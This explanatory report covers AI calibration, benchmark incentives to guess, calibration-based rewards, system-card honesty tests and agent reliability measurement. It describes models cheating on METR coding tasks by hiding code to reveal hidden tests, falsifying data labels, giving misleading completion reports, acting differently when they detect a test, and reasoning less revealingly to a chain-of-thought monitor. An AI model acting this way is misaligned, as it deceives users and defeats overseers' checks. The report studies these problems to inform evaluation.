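Some errors of this kind come from pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. The paper proves that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of them. A finished product could still avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", and the second half of the argument explains why post-training often fails to teach that.

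Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One guesses on all 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong on average, while the other abstains.

| Points for correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 / −3 / 0 | 60 | −20 |

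Under the first scoring rule, the model that gives 30 wrong answers scores 10 points higher. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under that rule, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for admitting doubt. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a coding agent that hands the repair task back to the engineer scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

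"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 3 at a threshold of 75% (the paper prints 2 for the latter, which doesn't match its formula). An engineer who gains 100 from a working patch, loses 400 from a broken one and gets nothing when the agent declines the job would want a penalty of 4, or a threshold of 80%.

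Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think a separate honesty test would do little while most other tests still reward guessing.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same mark to "30 September" and to "30 September, but I'm only 25% sure". Right-or-wrong grading therefore discourages abstaining but doesn't directly reward raising or lowering the stated confidence, so something else must be inflating it.

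### Earlier findings on preference tuning

Tuning on human preferences may be one cause of overconfidence. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score well with the reward model. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models are biased towards responses that state high confidence. A model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by stating more confidence, without becoming more accurate.

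OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The charts cover the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, not confidence stated in words, and the two can differ. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites Tian's result and several studies in which reinforcement learning made models more overconfident.

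### A reward for accurate confidence

If training can inflate confidence because the reward ignores accuracy about it, an obvious fix is to put that accuracy into the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer, reason about how uncertain it is, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared-error penalty that the Brier score uses:

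reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. That leaves p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic reward, which is log(q) for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows the average of each reward, before any rescaling, for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

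| Stated confidence | Damani and colleagues' reward | *Rewarding Doubt* reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| 70% | **0.49** | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.45 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.41 | −1.39 |

Both rewards are highest at 70%, but the logarithmic one penalizes near-certainty much more. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points with the logarithmic reward and slightly less than 1 point with the other.

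A reward for calibration alone would give a model a reason to answer wrong on purpose. An answer with a 70% chance of being right incurs an average Brier penalty of 0.21 even when the model states exactly 70%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero incurs no penalty. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. A model that has a probability p of being right, and states it accurately, then receives an average reward of p², which is never below the zero it would receive for a deliberately wrong answer.

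Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one doesn't close the loophole. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would, on average, gain 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by training only the confidence. Their model writes its answer first, and the training then treats that answer as fixed.

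### What the rewards improve, and what they cost

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA (ECE / AUROC) | Accuracy on other sets | Other sets (ECE / AUROC) |
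|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 / 0.68 |

The scores in the middle row are almost exactly what a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration error equals the error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), and the AUROC is no better than chance. The right-or-wrong reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. On the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose.

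The calibration reward improved the average and also discrimination, which rescaling the stated confidence could not have improved. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. However, the answer token probabilities of the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the calibration-trained model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Their calibration error was 0.36, but rescaling could probably have removed much of it. A principal who has token probabilities and a record of past outcomes may therefore gain little from the calibration reward on familiar work. On the unfamiliar sets, the calibration reward did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for the token probabilities.

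Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty was much less effective. When the researchers asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to do so, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

The calibration reward lowered accuracy more in a second experiment, on mathematics. Accuracy in mathematics was almost the same under both rewards (72.9% and 72.7%), but on other subjects it was 52.5% under the right-or-wrong reward and 50.9% under the calibration reward. Another version of the model first learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty from DeepSeek-R1. It was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage made the model forget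 some of what it had learned.

*Rewarding Doubt* reports a larger gain. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, its method cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as expected from a method that leaves the answers alone. In the same comparison, two methods by Leng and colleagues that correct the reward model's bias made little difference, with calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36.

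The gain carried over unevenly to new subjects. Training on TriviaQA cut the model's calibration error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but left it almost unchanged on common-sense questions (0.28 before, 0.29 after). Its AUROC rose to about 0.65 on both, still far below the 0.86 on TriviaQA. The model trained by Damani and colleagues also remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

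### From questions to agents

Both papers trained models of 9 billion parameters or fewer on questions with a checkable answer. Neither trained an agent that uses tools over many steps, so their results don't show how well the rewards would work on software repair.

The same formula could apply to an agent's final report. The agent would submit a patch and state its confidence in it, and the tests would determine the reward. Its confidence would then match how often its patches pass the tests. That would be useful to the engineer only to the extent that the tests check for what she wants.

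Training an agent to state accurate confidence is harder on tasks without good tests. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could judge whether the answer is correct. The agent's confidence would then track the judge's scores. If the judge tends to give confident writing higher scores, as Leng and colleagues found with reward models, the training could teach the agent to be confident about work that only sounds good.

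### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one of the forms of honesty that Anthropic tests when assessing adherence to its constitution. The summary describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model that follows this norm will lose points on any benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining.

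OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using many varied examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec. It also explains that false reports deserve special attention because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. An honest report of what the agent did may be more useful to a principal than a confidence figure, because she can act on "I couldn't run the tests" without knowing how well the agent is calibrated.

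### What system cards measure

The Astra card compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three tests of honest and accurate reporting. For the last two results, both models ran at maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors | Any factual error, or a repeat of the flagged one | Astra made substantially fewer errors |
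| Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into dishonesty | A misleading final report, such as a false claim to have finished or verified something | Sol's rate was 4 times Astra's |
| A task that needs a search tool, with the tool unavailable | A final message that doesn't acknowledge the problem | Sol's rate was 10 times Astra's |

The first comparison may make Astra look better than it is because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. Suppose an older and a newer model each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same questions. On a set made up of the older model's errors, the newer model will look far better, although neither is more accurate overall. How much this matters here depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol.

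The other two tests measure something closer to what a principal needs to know, but they don't show how often Astra gives false reports in ordinary work. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, which should raise the rates above normal. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty. In an appendix added later that month, OpenAI reported similar tests of two other new models. GPT-6 Sol gave misleading coding reports at nearly an eighth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, and GPT-6 Luna at less than a third of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

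A fourth test used more typical work, 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and an automated monitor flagged misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. The low-severity flags often concerned overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. Astra received flags of severity 1 or 2 on 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories in which Astra had a lower rate than Sol.

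Part of that decline could be an artefact of the monitor, which judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor can catch an agent leaving doubts out of its report only if those doubts appear in its reasoning. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Fewer flags could mean more honest reports, less revealing reasoning, or both.

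The models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of detecting one in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained why Astra had fewer of the more serious flags (severity 3), OpenAI removed every task where either model showed such signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer than Sol.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person. At the highest effort setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples across Apollo's tests, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.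 *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that some behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6 but mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Apart from Apollo's work, these are developers' measurements of their own products. OpenAI chose the tasks, built the monitor and decided which results to publish. It also has a commercial interest in the new model looking better than the old one. It did publish unfavourable findings, including the less revealing reasoning and a rise in flags for searching for credentials. But outsiders can't rerun the Codex simulation, because it uses OpenAI's internal conversations.

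The broken-search test is much easier to copy. A principal can disable a tool that her agent needs, give it several ordinary tasks, and count how many of its final reports mention the problem. She gets a rate for her own agent and kind of work without having to judge the work's quality.

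## What a capability score tells a principal

If an agent's own estimates are unreliable, the engineer can look up its score on a published test. Most tests report one average success rate from a single attempt at each task, but two agents with the same average can need very different handling.

Suppose agents A and B each succeed in 90% of their runs on the same 100 tasks. Agent A has a 90% chance of solving each task, independently on each run. Agent B always solves 90 of the tasks and never solves the other 10.

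| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |

With the payoffs from the earlier example, the engineer should check every patch from A, which earns her 66 per task. Once she has learned which ten tasks B can't do, she can do those herself and merge B's patches for the other 90 without reading them, which earns her 93 per task.

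She gets that extra 27 only if she can recognise the tasks B fails. If those tasks have nothing visible in common, a new job has a 90% chance of success with either agent, and B is worth no more to her than A. When a quick test catches every failure, A is the better choice, because she can rerun it until the patch passes, while B would fail the same ten tasks every time.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

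Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for differences like this one. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
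| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent for its confidence after each task and compare it with the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Have another model look for broken rules and rate the damage |

Their revised paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second consists of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds.

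To create the disturbances, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made some tool calls fail. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it, so that differences between runs would come from other sources, such as server load.

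Outcome consistency for one task is (2 × success rate − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that it fails all five times. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Agent B would score 1. Agent A would average about 0.71 over five runs, and 0.64 if the runs continued indefinitely.

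Older consistency figures are not comparable with these. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

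### Small gains in reliability

Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with an accuracy of 25.7% but a reliability of 0.82. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79.

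The two scales make the contrast between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability look larger than it is. Across both benchmarks, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. From the first agent to the second, the failure rate and the shortfall from perfect reliability fall by fairly similar proportions, 70% and 58%.

Some of the gain in reliability also only reflects higher accuracy, because the Brier score depends on the success rate. An agent that is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its successes from its failures scores 0.75 for predictability at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. The separate metrics are therefore more useful to a principal than the overall score.

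Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, and GPT-5.5's is 0.60 on GAIA. If GPT-5.5 had the same 62.8% chance of solving every question, like agent A, its outcome consistency over five runs would be about 0.25. If it always solved the same questions, like agent B, it would be 1. GPT-5.5 is about halfway between these, so learning which questions it fails would help its user, who still couldn't predict many of its failures.

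An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency because it mostly fails the same tasks every time. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

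Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but all the agents are still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and in some recent models got worse. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate agent (80.0%) shares the lowest AUROC, 0.54. The printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, which may explain part of that low figure if the agent gives many tasks the same confidence.

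Rewording the instructions affected agents more than tool failures did. On GAIA, one agent kept only 66% of its normal accuracy on paraphrased instructions, while another lost nothing. Some of the losses could come from paraphrases that dropped a detail. Most agents handled tool failures almost perfectly, but that test seems mild. The test software starts a fault in 20% of calls, but the code printed in the paper then retries automatically up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls would leave the agent with a fault to handle.

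Recent models also broke fewer of the safety rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The τ-bench results changed considerably when Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors such as wrong answers in the key. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. Princeton reports 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 sound tasks. An agent that solves a task properly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But the researchers dropped the faulty tasks instead of correcting them, so part of the improvement may be due to the dropped tasks being harder. Consistency and robustness did not improve as reliably.

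Rabanser and colleagues list several limits to their study. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and uses a language model to judge safety. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and agents run at normal randomness settings may be less reliable than the ones tested. The τ-bench figures also come from only 26 tasks.

A principal should demand more reliability from an agent as its autonomy increases. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

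### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A principal usually has some idea of how long a job would take a person. METR, a nonprofit research group, expresses capability in the same terms, as a time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how consistently it completes each one, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

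As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and the agent may take much more or less time. It therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work for ten hours.

Few principals would delegate a task with a 50% chance of success, and the engineer in the earlier example needed 64% even when she planned to check the result. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons indicates how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and so how much shorter a principal has to make tasks to get a success rate she can accept.

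Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks (its 50% horizon) and 80% of two-hour tasks (its 80% horizon). If its odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, these two figures determine its success rate at every other length.

| Success rate the engineer needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 64.3% (to delegate and check) | About 5 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
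| 94.4% (to merge unread) | About 22 minutes |
| 99% | About 3 minutes |

An agent with a headline 50% horizon of ten hours can therefore work unchecked only on jobs of up to about 22 minutes. A second agent with the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of five hours could work unchecked on jobs of up to about 2.4 hours. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the engineer's payoffs are the same for long and short jobs, although a long job usually takes more work to redo.

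A time horizon also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent with a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks may solve the same half of them every time, or it may solve each task on half of its attempts.

The estimates can be very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating.

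| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

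METR considers none of the three figures robust. The figure that counts cheating as failure seems the best guide to reliance, because an engineer who asked for a repair gains nothing from a patch that games the tests. It may understate capability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in the engineer's own work could be quite different.

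Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### From the test to the job

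Faulty tasks affect more than τ-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks, as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

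An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the full set), while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports that a separate audit of the whole set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

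Some of the faults make agents look worse than they are. A test may require a particular class name that the instructions never mention, or the instructions may suggest the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass and the agent looks better than it is.

The best pass rate on the set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can't explain all of those passes, since the agent-assisted review found them to be the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Models may have guessed the unstated requirements or already known the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because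 some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

The audit also affects how to read the overconfidence measured by Kaddour and colleagues, who drew their 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro. Suppose 30 of those tasks had faulty tests that rejected a sound patch from each model. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the reviewers' average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%, though by only four points for Claude. The GPT reviewer's AUROC would rise from 0.58 to about 0.65 if it had rated those patches like other sound ones. Even on this extreme assumption, the reviewers were overconfident and the GPT reviewer ranked patches poorly, but faulty tests could explain much of the measured overconfidence.

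A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model, stores its history and runs its tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model, one for each harness, on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

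| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The worst result with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above the best one with the Standard harness. A company that runs Astra in its own software and trims the history to save money might get results closer to those in the left-hand column. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real work, so neither column predicts success on an office task.

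Comparisons between models are misleading when the harnesses differ. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol scored much higher with its reasoning retained and its history compressed.

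Mistakes in a harness can also distort scores. When Princeton's researchers audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents could open a file that contained the right answer, or look up the answers on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The harness was also missing a component, which made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The revised results come from a repaired version.

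Models that recognise a test may behave differently during it than in real work, and METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment.

A principal can avoid some of these problems by testing the agent in her own software on past jobs whose outcomes she can judge. However, she needs many jobs to gather enough evidence to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the engineer's threshold of 5.6%, she would need 53 successes in a row on separate, representative jobs. Repeating ten jobs five times each would measure the agent's consistency but would not count as 50 separate jobs.

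### Predicting success from what a task demands

Few principals can run 53 trials for every kind of job, so it would help to predict success from features of the task. A time horizon uses one feature, the time a person would need. GAIA's three difficulty levels are based on the number of steps and tools a task needs. Accuracy falls at higher levels, as expected, but robustness shows no clear relationship with difficulty, and consistency rises for some models and falls for others.

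Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to many demands at once with their general ability scales. They rate how much each task demands of abilities such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, then use a model's results on the rated tasks to estimate its ability on each scale. They can then predict how the model will do on a new task before any agent attempts it. This could separate two ten-hour jobs that a time horizon treats alike, such as converting a program to another language with a full set of tests and working out why customers are leaving. The predictions still depend on rating the right demands, some of which are hard to measure.

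Open-ended research has several such demands. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent for each question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

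Before the experiment, twelve of Kirgis's collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They knew the harness but not the two research questions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% median chance of a "weak accept" or better | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections |
| 60% median chance of findings that would interest the original authors | A few minor findings did |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | The agents took them |
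| 9 of 11 expected errors that the agent couldn't resolve | The agents resolved all but one, a bug in the harness |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting faults | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

The forecasters were most clearly wrong about the engineering. The agents repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help on those steps. Most of the other forecasts were right about the direction, but two papers are far too few to show whether a 30% chance of acceptance was a good estimate.

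The agents' main weakness was judgement. Both proposed ideas much like those in the original papers, then rejected them after small tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budgets.

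The projects failed despite feedback. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. The rejections don't establish that the agents' own reviewer was a good judge, because it was never given a good paper.

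The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original harness is less likely to explain them. They found no sign that the Opus agents hid or misrepresented results, and the agents often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

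For a principal with a similar project, these results favour giving the agent the experiments and the literature search, and deciding for herself what evidence would answer the question. She could not have learned where to divide the work from an average score on software tasks.

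## Experiments on showing people a system's confidence and limits

Capability scores and confidence figures help people only if they read them correctly and act on them. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them an AI system's answers along with its confidence, hedged wording or a warning about its limits. People respond strongly to how confident an answer sounds. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how well the confidence matches the system's accuracy, and on whether they can do anything about an answer they doubt.

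### What readers infer from an answer

Most people who use a language model see only its prose, not its token probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well that prose conveys the model's confidence. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Participants saw a model's answer to each question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

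| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5, exams (ECE / AUROC) | PaLM2, exams (ECE / AUROC) | GPT-4o mini, trivia (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.141 / 0.781 |
| Readers', with ordinary explanations | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.165 / 0.593 |
| Readers', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 / 0.694 | 0.225 / 0.652 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The model's token probabilities separated the two fairly well, so the explanations left out available information about which answers were likely to be right.

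The readers' overconfidence is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions that spread the model's confidence roughly evenly from low to high, which made hard questions more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected 85% would look overconfident in the experiment while being right about ordinary trivia. The choice of questions can't explain much of the result for PaLM2, which got 50% of the chosen questions right and 51% of the full set.

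In a second round, each model's responses included a statement that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest responses had no explanation, only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers' estimates rose with the stated confidence, as they should, but also with length. Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

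An agent's report on a finished job is often much longer than 115 words. If the same effect holds for such reports, a principal may trust a thorough-looking report more than a short one even when it gives no better reason for trust.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model said "I am not sure" only when its token probabilities were low. They reanalyzed the second round, keeping only responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

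Matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC between readers and models. The researchers picked the cutoffs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over every pair of cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The pattern was the same for a further 81 people who saw explanations with more varied hedges.

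Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the exam groups, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know a better one, so matched wording didn't raise their accuracy. The same information could help an engineer more, because if she doubts a patch, she can run more tests or write the fix herself.

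Telling a model to hedge can also change its answer. When asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure of that answer, it ended its explanation with a wrong answer.

### How much the phrase matters

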